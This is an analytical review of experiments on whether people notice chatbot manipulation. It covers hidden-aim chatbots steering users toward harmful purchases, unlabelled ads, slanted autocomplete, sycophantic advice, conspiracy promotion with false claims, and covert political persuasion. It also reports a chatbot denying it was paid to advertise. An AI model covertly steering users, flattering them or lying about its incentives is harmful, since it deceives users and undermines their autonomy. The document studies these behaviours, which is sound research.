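Suppose Dana has a higher opinion of paid apps after her conversation, and a researcher wants to know whether she noticed the chatbot's influence. The researcher can ask her outright whether the chatbot was one-sided and whether it changed her mind. If she says no to both, that is fairly strong evidence that she didn't notice, though she may be too embarrassed to admit that she did. If the researcher only invites comments and Dana doesn't mention being steered, the evidence is weaker, because she may have noticed it and written about something else. A rating of how helpful or likeable she found the chatbot is weaker still, because people often like salespeople whose aims are obvious.

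Asking people directly whether a chatbot tried to influence them can itself make them suspicious, so researchers can save the question for last and also ask people who used a neutral chatbot. If equal shares of both groups say yes, people could not tell the two chatbots apart.

Users who deny that a chatbot influenced them may be right. If a chatbot changes the minds of one user in ten, the other nine are correct to say that it did not change theirs. The share of users who deny being influenced therefore does not measure how many were influenced without noticing.

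### Chatbots with a hidden aim

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) asked 233 people to imagine being an invented user who needed advice. Some participants dealt with purchases, such as a fitness tracker, and others with emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem came with four options, one designed to be the best and three designed to be harmful. One kind of harmful product, for example, had a low initial price but required a subscription that would eventually take the user over budget.

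Participants rated the options, talked with one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral version was meant to help. The second had secret instructions to promote one of the harmful options, and the third had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics, such as charm and guilt trips.

| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim plus tactics |
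|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, financial | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Found the chatbot helpful, financial | 97.5% | 86.8% | 78.9% |
| Found the chatbot helpful, emotional | 87.1% | 86.4% | 75.6% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, financial | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned signs of a hidden motive, emotional | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

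The paper's abstract gives different financial figures for two of the groups, 35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the hidden aim alone. Even by those figures, the hidden aim raised the rate of harmful switches by 26.5 percentage points.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that participants were largely unaware of the manipulation. They based this on the helpfulness ratings and on what people happened to write in their comments, without asking participants whether they suspected the chatbot of an ulterior motive. The shares in the last two rows are therefore minimum figures for how many noticed. In the financial tasks, people mentioned a hidden motive about twice as often when the chatbot had the list of tactics, but they switched to harmful options no more often. With about 39 people in each group, the difference in mentions is roughly six people, so this only hints that tactics can arouse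 suspicion without adding influence. The 2.5% in the neutral group is probably one person, whose suspicion was unfounded.

The participants were choosing for someone else and had no money at stake, so they may have thought less carefully than real buyers would. The researchers explained the best choices to everyone at the end and did no follow-up, so the study cannot show how long the new preferences would have lasted.

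### Advertisements in the answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, tested a chatbot with an aim closer to the one in Dana's conversation. They had 179 people use a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter, then for anything they liked. Some people used an ordinary chatbot, while others used one that worked products into its answers, either with no label or with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner. Each of the three versions ran on either GPT-4o or the older GPT-3.5, which made six groups of about 30.

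The researchers told participants they were assessing the chatbot's personality. Participants first rated the chatbot's qualities, then said whether they had noticed products or brands. The researchers then asked whether the chatbot had been advertising to them or trying to manipulate them. Because of this order, any suspicion the later questions raised could not affect the early ratings.

In each group that received advertisements, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw that the chatbot mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn and assumed it chose them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others thought the product links were sources. About half of those who had the "Sponsored" link said they had not noticed it. People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated it as more credible and helpful than those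 who used it without advertisements did.

These users could see the promotional wording, and many could name the brands, but they did not notice that the aim was to sell. Most critical comments came after the questions turned to products and advertising, when some participants called the practice manipulative. Suspicious users could not confirm their suspicions by asking the chatbot. One reported asking whether it was being paid to advertise, and it said no.

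The study provides much weaker evidence on whether the advertisements changed anyone's opinion. Tang and colleagues did not measure what people thought of the products beforehand and relied mainly on open-ended answers, in which users of the unlabelled GPT-4o version described being influenced more often than others did. Tang and Shin's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026) reports that many of the study's participants said the AI had affected their decisions, but people also reported being influenced by ordinary suggestions, such as tips on baking bread. Users can recognise that a chatbot's advice changed their plans without realising that someone might have paid for it.

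### Writing assistants with a hidden slant

Writing assistants that suggest how to finish a sentence run on the same kind of model as chatbots, but the user does most of the writing and may not think of the assistant as arguing for anything. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023), 1,506 Americans wrote a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone, and the rest had an assistant that favoured one side, which they were not told.

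Afterwards, 45% of people who used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved people about as far in the other direction (d = 0.19).

The researchers then asked participants whether the assistant's suggestions had been "reasonable and balanced". They had not been balanced, since 86% of the full sentences it suggested supported its assigned side. Yet only 10% of participants who shared the assistant's opinion disagreed with that description, along with 30% of those who held the opposite opinion. The researchers also asked whether the assistant had "inspired or changed my thinking and argument". About 34% of participants who shared its opinion said yes, as did roughly 20% of those who did not.

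This is much better evidence than a helpfulness rating, though each question combines two things, and someone could find a suggestion reasonable without finding it balanced. The answers are stronger evidence that people missed the slant than that they missed its influence on them. The slant was real, and most people failed to report it. Most people also denied being influenced, but many of them may have been right, because a rise from 35% to 45% requires only one participant in ten to change their answer, and more than that admitted to some influence.

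The researchers did not ask participants for their opinions before they started writing, because stating an opinion might have committed them to it. Instead, they asked participants at the end what they had thought beforehand. The assistant had slightly shifted these recollections too, much as people in the older persuasion experiments misremembered their earlier views.

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) followed this up with two experiments on 2,582 people. *Science Advances* published the experiments in March 2026. According to Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 of the participants wrote about standardised testing in education. Some wrote alone, some had an assistant that favoured testing, and some read a list of the assistant's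 arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. The list had a smaller effect, so the arguments do not fully explain the change. Attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30% who accepted no suggested words.

In the other experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks in advance, so they did not have to rely on participants' memory of their earlier views. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking. People with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions did not change. Most users again called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

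The researchers also told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others right after. According to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, they expected this to help because similar warnings have protected people against misinformation. Neither warning reduced the shift. The assistant's influence therefore did not depend on its bias being secret, even though most people did not notice the bias on their own.

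Williams-Ceci gave Dolan several possible explanations. People may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, infer their opinions from their own words, or find that the assistant's arguments come to mind more easily. Any of these would be hard to notice because writers are focused on their own essays. The experiments were not designed to test which explanation is correct, and they measured only short-term effects.

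### Chatbots that take the user's side

When a user tells a sycophantic chatbot about a quarrel, she can see that it agrees with her, but not that it would probably have agreed with the other person too. To find that out, she would need to read a conversation that she was not part of.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11 models, chatbots approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

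The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone in a dispute and read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of what that person had done. In the third, 800 participants described a real conflict of their own to one of two versions of GPT-4o and discussed it over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed one version to treat the participant's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unacceptable.

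| Difference between approving and disapproving replies, on a seven-point scale | Imagined dispute, varying the tone | Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far participants felt in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the imagined disputes. About 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Yet people rated the approving replies as better, trusted their source more and were more willing to return to it. Telling participants that a human had written the reply raised their trust in it without changing how much it influenced them.

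The evidence on awareness comes from what people said about objectivity. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Such comments were about as common among people who had used the disapproving chatbot, according to an earlier version of the paper, also called *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In the experiment that varied the stated source, replies had more influence on participants who rated the adviser as more objective.

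These findings suggest that people mistook automatic approval for an independent opinion. They do not show that people fail to distinguish a biased adviser from a fair one, because both the approving and disapproving chatbots in the live chats gave verdicts fixed in advance. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. The gap of 1.04 points therefore combines any increase in confidence from approval with any decrease from criticism. The researchers measured all this immediately after the reply or conversation, so they could not tell whether anyone was still refusing to apologise a week later.

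### Chatbots that argue for false claims

In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, chatbots argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. The researchers checked the theories with a search-based language model, which classified 91% of them as false. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a version of GPT-4o that had lost nearly all its safeguards, belief started at about 55 on a scale from 0 to 100. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 when the chatbot debunked it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects in the second experiment, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9.

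About a quarter of the checkable claims made by the promoting chatbot were plainly false, yet people rated it as the better source. In the first experiment, its arguments scored 4.11 out of 5 for strength, against 3.84 for the debunking chatbot. For providing new information, the scores were 6.15 and 5.14 out of 10. (A pooled analysis in the same paper describes overall ratings as higher for debunking, which contradicts its abstract and its discussion.)

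Participants also rated how biased the chatbot was, and the averages for the two versions were nearly identical and close to the middle of the scale. Although this was a direct question, the answers are hard to treat as mistakes, since both chatbots had instructions to argue one side whatever the evidence. People seem to have missed the falsehoods. The high scores for argument strength suggest this, but they are less direct evidence than a question about whether the chatbot had made anything up. People had also picked theories they half believed, so they may have enjoyed having their suspicions confirmed.

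Spotting false statements would not have been enough to protect participants. In the first experiment, the quarter of conversations in which the chatbot promoted a belief with the most accurate claims still raised that belief by 10.7 points. When the researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, promotion raised belief by 4.6 points. A chatbot can mislead people with true statements, which is called *paltering*, by stressing suspicious facts and leaving out the ordinary explanation.

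The fourth experiment compared four newer models. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. The effect of a hidden instruction to mislead people therefore depends heavily on the model.

After the final ratings, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. An explicit correction can evidently undo this influence, at least immediately. But because everyone received the correction, the experiments cannot show how long the false beliefs would have lasted without it.

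### Moral judgements two weeks later

The moral-judgement study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, did test whether its effects lasted. The researchers recruited 53 participants at the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a nine-point scale. The participants discussed four of the cases with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with one that kept to non-moral matters. About two weeks later, 47 of them rated the cases again.

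For cases that participants had first judged leniently, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44 after the conversation and was 4.67 two weeks later. For cases they had first judged severely, it fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. The changes lasted through the two weeks, but the further movement during that time was too small to distinguish from chance.

These figures are harder to interpret because the chatbot's direction depended on each participant's first rating. It argued for leniency if the rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. People who give an unusually high or low rating tend to give a more moderate one next time even without any influence (*regression to the mean*), which would look just like successful persuasion here. Ratings in the control conversations stayed stable, but they started near the middle of the scale, where we would expect little regression.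 The researchers report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out, though choosing the direction at random would have been more convincing.

This study has the best evidence of lasting change but the weakest evidence that participants were unaware of the steering. The claim that they were unaware rests on the two chatbots' similar ratings for liking and convincingness, which do not measure whether anyone noticed. The similarity is also uncertain, because a non-significant difference among 53 people does not establish that there was no difference. For liking, the reported result is compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about zero to half a standard deviation.

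### Which results show manipulation

| Experiments | Was there a manipulation attempt? | Evidence of an effect | Evidence that people did not notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful options (Sabour and colleagues) | Yes, with a secret and harmful aim | Strong for hypothetical choices | Fairly weak: helpfulness ratings and unprompted comments |
| Advertisements (Tang and colleagues) | Yes, where the advertisements had no label | Weak | Moderate: direct questions about products and advertising |
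| Writing assistants (Jakesch and colleagues; Williams-Ceci and colleagues) | Yes, because the researchers set the slant and hid it | Strong | Strong for the slant, moderate for the effect |
| Sycophantic advice (Cheng and colleagues) | Yes in the live chats; disputed for ordinary chatbots | Strong, but with no neutral comparison | Moderate: comments and ratings about objectivity |
| Conspiracy theories (Costello and colleagues) | Yes, often with false claims | Strong | Moderate for bias, weaker for falsehood |
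| Moral judgements (*Brief chatbot interactions*) | Yes, with a secret aim | Moderate | Weak: liking and convincingness |

Nearly every row contains an attempt because researchers usually have to build one to study it, so the label is less informative about similar behaviour outside the laboratory. A chatbot that secretly steers buyers to a bad product, or invents evidence for a conspiracy theory on instruction, is manipulative on almost any philosophical account. The debunking chatbots also had an undisclosed aim. Like a chatbot that secretly encourages healthy coping, they made an attempt in the broad sense used here, but not every account would class them as manipulative.

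Writing assistants are harder to classify. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called their influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. That description fits an assistant whose maker chose its slant. But a model can also pick up a slant from its training text without anyone choosing it or knowing about it. Its suggestions might change people's views just as much and be just as hard to notice, but under most of the philosophical accounts this would be unnoticed influence rather than manipulation.

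Sycophancy in ordinary chatbots falls between these cases. Nobody told the 11 models that Cheng and colleagues tested to side with people who had behaved badly, so whether their approval counts as manipulation depends on whether manipulation requires intention. The effect on a person who decides not to apologise after such a conversation is the same either way.

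## Suspicion that does not protect, and suspicion without influence

Most people in those experiments gave no sign of noticing the steering. In other experiments, many participants noticed that a chatbot was biased or was influencing them, but opinions or choices still shifted. It is hard to tell whether noticing helps at all, because people who spot a bias may still change their minds less than they would have without noticing it.

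### Recognising a political slant

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, talk with GPT-3.5. The researchers added hidden text to each message instructing the model to respond as a "radical left US Democrat", a "radical right US Republican" or a neutral citizen. Participants used the chatbot to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which restricts the grounds for divorce. They also played a mayor dividing spare money between schools, welfare, public safety and veterans, and asked the chatbot for advice.

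The biased versions influenced people from the opposing party. Democrats who talked with the conservative version cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked with the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more. All four changes differed reliably from those in the neutral group.

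At the end of the study, the researchers asked participants whether the AI models had been "biased in any way". Of the 188 people who had used a biased version, 101 (54%) said the models likely or definitely had been. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that noticing the bias had reduced its influence. In a news report on the study, *Just a few chats with a biased AI can alter your political opinions*, Petrova (2025) wrote that the people who noticed were "just as influenced" as those who did not.

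That is more than the analysis can support. The researchers scored a move to the left as negative and a move to the right as positive, then estimated a single effect of noticing the bias for both versions together. Suppose noticing halved the influence of each version. People who noticed the liberal chatbot's bias would end up to the right of those who missed it, while people who noticed the conservative chatbot's bias would end up to the left of those who missed it. These differences would largely cancel out, so the estimate could be close to zero even if noticing helped a lot. Estimating the effect separately for each version would avoid this problem.

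Fisher and colleagues mention two other weaknesses. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference, and they could not randomly assign who noticed the bias. People who noticed it may already have been harder or easier to persuade. The experiment therefore shows that a group can move substantially when about half its members recognise the bias, but not that those members moved as far as the rest.

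In one of the published conversations, a chatbot advised a Democrat to put public safety and veterans ahead of schools. The participant replied "Are you sure?" and objected that schools were already underfunded, but after more arguments from the chatbot, moved ten points of the budget from education to veterans.

### Personalised advice

In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), people noticed the influence itself. The 240 participants, all Americans who had invested in the stock market, ranked three real but unnamed drug companies as long-term investments. The researchers had chosen the companies so that any order was defensible. Participants then talked with GPT-5.4 and ranked the companies again. The chatbot argued for an order the researchers had assigned in advance, but presented it as its own judgement.

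For half the participants, the chatbot tied every reply to a fact about their life, such as their job, household or income. The evidence and the recommendation stayed the same.

| | Without personal details | With personal details |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their ranking | 35.0% | 59.2% |
| Felt that the advice drew on their situation (1–7) | 3.39 | 5.57 |
| Felt influenced by the chatbot (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
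| Thought the chatbot's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
| Moral trust, such as finding it ethical and sincere (0–7) | 4.98 | 5.05 |

Participants could tell that the chatbot was using their personal details and reported more influence when it did, but they did not trust it any less. The researchers conclude that people can recognise influence without resisting it.

Participants may not have needed much self-knowledge to recognise the chatbot's influence. They rated it after ranking the companies a second time, with the conversation still on the screen. Anyone who had just changed their ranking had an obvious reason to say that the chatbot had affected it. The experiment also didn't vary whether people noticed the personalisation, so it can't show how much they would have changed their rankings if they hadn't noticed it.

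It is also unclear why participants should have resisted. If all three companies are reasonable choices, a person can follow a relevant argument, say so afterwards and have nothing to regret. But participants did not know that the chatbot would have argued for a different order if they had arrived a little earlier or later. They recognised that it had influenced them and partly how, but not the aim, and knowing the aim would have given them a reason to ignore the advice.

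The effect on choices was narrower than the change in rankings suggests. No money was at stake, and the personal details made no detectable difference to how likely people said they were to invest in the company the chatbot favoured. The study also had no group that ranked the companies twice without talking to a chatbot, so some of the 35% might have reconsidered anyway.

### A chatbot that always disagrees

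Distrust does not reliably prevent influence either. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, had 83 students discuss whether economic growth helps protect the environment. One chatbot gave arguments on both sides, another agreed with whatever the student said, and a third always disagreed.

| Chatbot | Changed their position | Average trust (1–7) |
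|---|---|---|
| Gave both sides | 9 of 29 (31%) | 5.49 |
| Always agreed | 9 of 27 (33%) | 5.17 |
| Always disagreed | 16 of 27 (59%) | 4.56 |

The chatbot that people trusted least changed the most minds, but only its difference from the balanced chatbot was statistically reliable. To measure trust, the researchers asked, among other things, whether the advice seemed objective, with "no hidden agenda". Low trust may therefore include some suspicion, but they did not ask separately whether the chatbot was trying to manipulate anyone.

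Participants' comments suggest why distrust and influence went together. Eight people praised the disagreeing chatbot's logic and reasoning, while three called it pushy or rigid. Its counterarguments could give someone a reason to reconsider and also make the conversation unpleasant. Two people complained that it changed its own opinion, and one of them therefore found it unreliable. The chatbot had a hidden rule to disagree with whatever they said, so it had to switch sides whenever they agreed with it. They noticed the switching but did not work out the rule.

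The measure of opinion change was crude. The researchers counted a move from "agree" to "not sure" as a change, and a third of the students changed position even when the chatbot agreed with them, so ordinary wavering probably accounts for many of the changes. Students did not rate the chatbot until after a second discussion, in which a research assistant also disagreed with them.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

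Participants in these three experiments had to discuss the subject the researchers hoped to influence them on. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails may never raise that subject, and a chatbot that raises it unprompted risks revealing the attempt to influence them. In May 2025, for instance, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

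*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested covert persuasion in more ordinary use. The researchers built a chatbot service with web search, voice and file uploads, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups. The topic was universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone.

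| Group | People | For eight weeks | In the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | 1,422 | A chatbot that argued against their view of basic income when it saw an opening | A chat about autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | An ordinary chatbot | A chat about autumn |
| Overt | 632 | An ordinary chatbot | One chat that argued against their view of basic income |

The covert chatbot had a hidden instruction to mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on jobs, money or taxes, and to add a sentence or two for or against it. It could do this at most once per conversation, and only where the point fitted naturally. Participants who were neutral at the start were randomly assigned arguments for or against basic income. Participants in every group earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

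In the final survey, everyone answered three questions about basic income before and after the short chat. The control and overt groups had received the same treatment until that chat, so the researchers compared the covert group with the two combined. To measure the effect of the overt conversation, they compared the overt and control groups' answers after the chat.

Participants also rated how strongly they felt that the chatbot was biased and trying to persuade them. The covert and control groups rated the service they had used for eight weeks. The researchers compared ratings of the overt conversation with the control group's ratings of the chat about autumn.

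| Difference from the comparison group | Covert, eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude towards basic income, in the direction argued | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Support for paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, in the direction argued | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| "Trying to persuade" | 0.128 SD | 1.55 SD |
| "Felt biased" | 0.120 SD | 1.28 SD |

Eight weeks of covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of one overt conversation. Plausible values for the covert effect range from about zero to 0.069 standard deviations (95% confidence interval). The one-point change in support for the monthly payment was too small to distinguish from chance. Seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed no detectable effect at any stage and no clear sign of one building up.

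### Why the covert effect was small

Over the eight weeks, 40% of the covert group had no conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic, so the researchers added an economic news story and a set of suggested economic questions to the service. They did this for all three groups to keep the comparison fair. Even so, the chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations.

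The chatbot did not always argue its assigned side when it mentioned basic income, especially when it was meant to oppose the policy. It often began by acknowledging the policy's benefits. On average, people in the covert group had only 1.2 conversations in which it argued the assigned side.

Low exposure explains only part of the result. Among people who completed the final survey, being in the covert group raised the chance of receiving at least one such argument by 51 percentage points. If the arguments affected only the people who received them, their average effect was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 SD, which is still only a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. The researchers also used people's earlier chats to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings. The third with the most predicted openings received more than twice as many arguments as the third with the fewest, but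 their attitudes moved no further.

The covert arguments were probably too slight to have much effect. In a typical covert conversation that raised basic income, the sentences naming it totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. Some people in the covert group had also encountered the topic weeks before the final survey, whereas the overt group answered right after the conversation. Among people whose chats had offered an opening to raise basic income in the previous 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099 SD. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the data, and what people chose to talk about determined who was in it, so it is only weak evidence that the effect fades.

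The same chatbot could be more persuasive when the conversation stayed on topic. In an earlier test on the service, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly instructed either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. Attitudes were 0.17 SD more favourable among participants who got the one-sided argument than among those who got the balanced account, and the difference was still 0.10 SD three weeks later. The difference was no longer detectable by the final survey, about nine weeks after the researchers had removed the instructions.

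### Did hiding the aim help?

The overt conversation was much more noticeable and much more effective. People could tell that it was trying to persuade them, but on average it still shifted their views. Its openness may not explain the larger effect, because it was also longer, stayed on one subject and took place just before the survey. The social media test suggests that a hidden aim can also have a sizeable effect if people spend a conversation on the subject.

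The covert chatbot raised people's sense that the service was "trying to persuade" by 0.128 SD, almost four times its effect on their attitudes. If only people who received an argument became more suspicious, their suspicion rose by about 0.25 SD on average. The overt conversation's effect on perceived persuasion was also about four times its effect on attitudes. By this rough measure, hiding the chatbot's aim reduced suspicion and influence in similar proportion.

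These ratios are imprecise. The true covert effect on attitudes could be anywhere from near zero to twice the estimate, and SDs on different questions are not equivalent. The researchers added the perception questions to their plan shortly before the final survey and treated them as exploratory. After they corrected for the number of questions, the two covert results only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

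Most people in the covert group did not notice either. The rise of 0.128 SD equals 0.131 points on a five-point scale, the same as if about one person in eight had answered one point higher and everyone else had answered as before. The averages do not show whether the people who became suspicious were the same people whose attitudes changed. Neither rating measures perceived manipulation directly, though the bias rating comes closer.

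The covert group was slightly less willing to recommend the service or keep using it, by 0.113 SD in each case. Yet they trusted the service about as much as the others did and sent about as many messages, so a company that tracked only trust and usage would have missed this difference. Payment for regular use may have hidden any wish to leave.

Velez and colleagues note reasons the effect could be smaller or larger outside their study. Opinions on basic income should be fairly easy to move because the issue is low-profile, so a more divisive subject might produce an even smaller effect. But a company might produce a larger one by training a model to persuade instead of relying on a short instruction, or by letting it raise the subject more forcefully. Participants also knew that they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, which may have made them more watchful than ordinary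 users. The researchers cancelled a survey planned for four weeks later because the first effect was very small, so nobody knows how long either effect lasted.

### Suspicion of neutral chatbots

The 0.128 SD is a difference between groups, so it excludes any suspicion that an ordinary chatbot attracts. This is useful for measuring the effect of covert persuasion. But Velez and colleagues do not report how many people in the control group thought their chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, so their experiment gives no rate of unfounded suspicion.

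Fisher and colleagues do not report how often people called the neutral version biased, but their counts of correct and incorrect answers imply that 17 of the 111 people who used it (15%) did. With so few people, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 23%. Among people who used the biased versions, 54% called them biased, so people's answers did distinguish biased versions from the neutral one, though far from perfectly.

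The way researchers ask probably matters. When Sabour and colleagues counted unprompted comments about a neutral chatbot, almost nobody mentioned a hidden motive. A direct question gives people an idea they might not have had, and "biased in any way" is easy to agree with. The experiments also measured different things, perceived slant and suspected motive, so the 15% cannot be used to estimate how many people would accuse a neutral chatbot of manipulation.

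Some of the 17 may have been right to be suspicious. The neutral chatbot had a hidden instruction to respond as a neutral citizen, but its effect was not perfectly neutral. After talking with it, both Democrats and Republicans became more supportive of policies that liberals usually favour, such as allowing more apartment buildings. The researchers suggest that people may simply have found something to like once they learned about these unfamiliar policies, but a user who felt a pull in that direction would still have been noticing a real effect.

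Neutral chatbots can also sound as if they are trying to persuade. Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to label the persuasion techniques in the budget conversations and found no reliable difference between the two biased versions and the neutral one. All three often appealed to values or authority and repeated themselves, so a user who treats these habits as signs of bias would suspect every version equally. The biased versions differed in what they emphasised. For example, the conservative one talked more about security and defence. A user needs some idea of what a balanced answer would have included to recognise that as a slant.

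### Disagreement mistaken for bias

Suppose a neutral chatbot tells Dana that her breathing exercise is unlikely to be enough on its own. She likes the exercise, so she may find it easier to believe that the chatbot is selling something than that she is wrong. If people often reason this way, unfounded suspicion would depend mostly on the chatbot's conclusions rather than its behavior.

The best evidence for this comes from Song and colleagues, who randomized whether the chatbot agreed or disagreed with students. A hidden rule fixed which side each chatbot took. Students trusted the agreeing one more (5.17 against 4.56), so the hidden rule does not explain their lower trust in the disagreeing one. But neither chatbot was neutral, and the trust score combines several questions, only some of which concern impartiality.

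In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving problems with a chatbot, the chatbot attributed one participant's trouble to overfitting, in which a statistical model learns its training examples too closely. The participant rated the chatbot's reliability as low because they still doubted this explanation at the end. The researchers treat this as a case of too little reliance on the chatbot, but the participant thought the chatbot was mistaken, not that it was trying to mislead.

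Rahman and colleagues found the same distinction in their investment study. The further a participant's first ranking was from the chatbot's, the less correct they thought its advice was (a correlation of −0.23). But initial disagreement had almost no relation to moral trust (−0.03), which covered how ethical and sincere the chatbot seemed.

Users also did not find a chatbot much less fair when it criticised their behaviour. In the sycophancy study by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the disapproving chatbot objective in 8% of comments and the approving one in 7%, though these figures do not measure how many participants thought either chatbot was biased.

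People may also expect less of an agenda from a chatbot than from a person. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which people saw chatbots as less biased and less intent on persuading than human sources, and were less resistant to opposing views as a result. But in Ballot and colleagues' debates about COVID-19, people felt more pressure from a partner they knew to be an AI. The topic may explain the difference, since those participants already had negative attitudes to the vaccine.

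Disagreement therefore seems to lower people's opinion of an answer more reliably than it makes them suspect a motive. None of these studies tested whether disagreement explains suspicion of a neutral chatbot. Fisher and colleagues asked participants how many of the chatbot's comments they disagreed with, so their data could show whether the 17 people who called the neutral version biased also disagreed with it most. The answer would be tentative because the group is so small. A firmer test would randomly vary whether an honest chatbot's conclusion matched the user's opinion, keep the quality of its evidence the same, and ask users whether the chatbot had been trying to steer them.

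## How often perceived manipulation matches real influence

There seems to be no published figure for how closely a user's sense of being manipulated by a chatbot tracks the change in that user's beliefs. The closest studies either compare a milder judgement, such as how helpful or influential an AI's reply was, with changes in people's ratings, or test whether manipulative wording predicts those changes. Average perceptions seem to follow average influence fairly well, but one person's judgement is a weak guide to how much that person was influenced.

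### What counts as a match

Suppose researchers give 100 people Dana's selling chatbot and another 100 a neutral one. Everyone rates paid apps before and after the conversation, then says whether the chatbot was manipulating them. If the selling chatbot changes ratings more on average, and more of its users feel manipulated, perception and influence match *between groups*. They matched in the eight-week field experiment on basic income, where the overt conversation changed more opinions and was also perceived as far more intended to persuade than the covert chatbot.

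Matching averages can hide a complete mismatch among individuals. Suppose the selling chatbot's users moved by 14 points on average because half of them moved by 28 points and the other half didn't move. If only those who didn't move became suspicious, then nobody who felt manipulated had changed their mind.

A *correlation between individuals* would expose this, because it would be strongly negative within the selling group. If you picked two users at random and bet that the one who felt more manipulated also moved further, you would win 50 times in 100 with a correlation of zero. If both measures follow bell curves, you would win about 58 times with a correlation of 0.24 and 67 times with a correlation of 0.5.

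The correlation between perceived manipulation and belief shift can be low even when users are perceptive. Someone who correctly spots a sales pitch may resist it, and will then report a lot of manipulation but show no change in belief. The correlation therefore depends on both how well people notice attempts and how well they resist them. Asking users how much the chatbot *influenced* them avoids part of this problem, since a perceptive user who resisted would answer "not much".

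### Hits, false alarms and d′

Researchers can also compare users' yes-or-no judgments about manipulation with the instructions each chatbot received. The *hit rate* is the share of the selling chatbot's users who say it was manipulating them. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of the neutral chatbot's users who say the same. A hit rate means little without a false-alarm rate, which the dark-patterns experiment by Shi and colleagues lacked.

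A measure called *sensitivity*, or d′ (pronounced "d prime"), combines the two rates:

> d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

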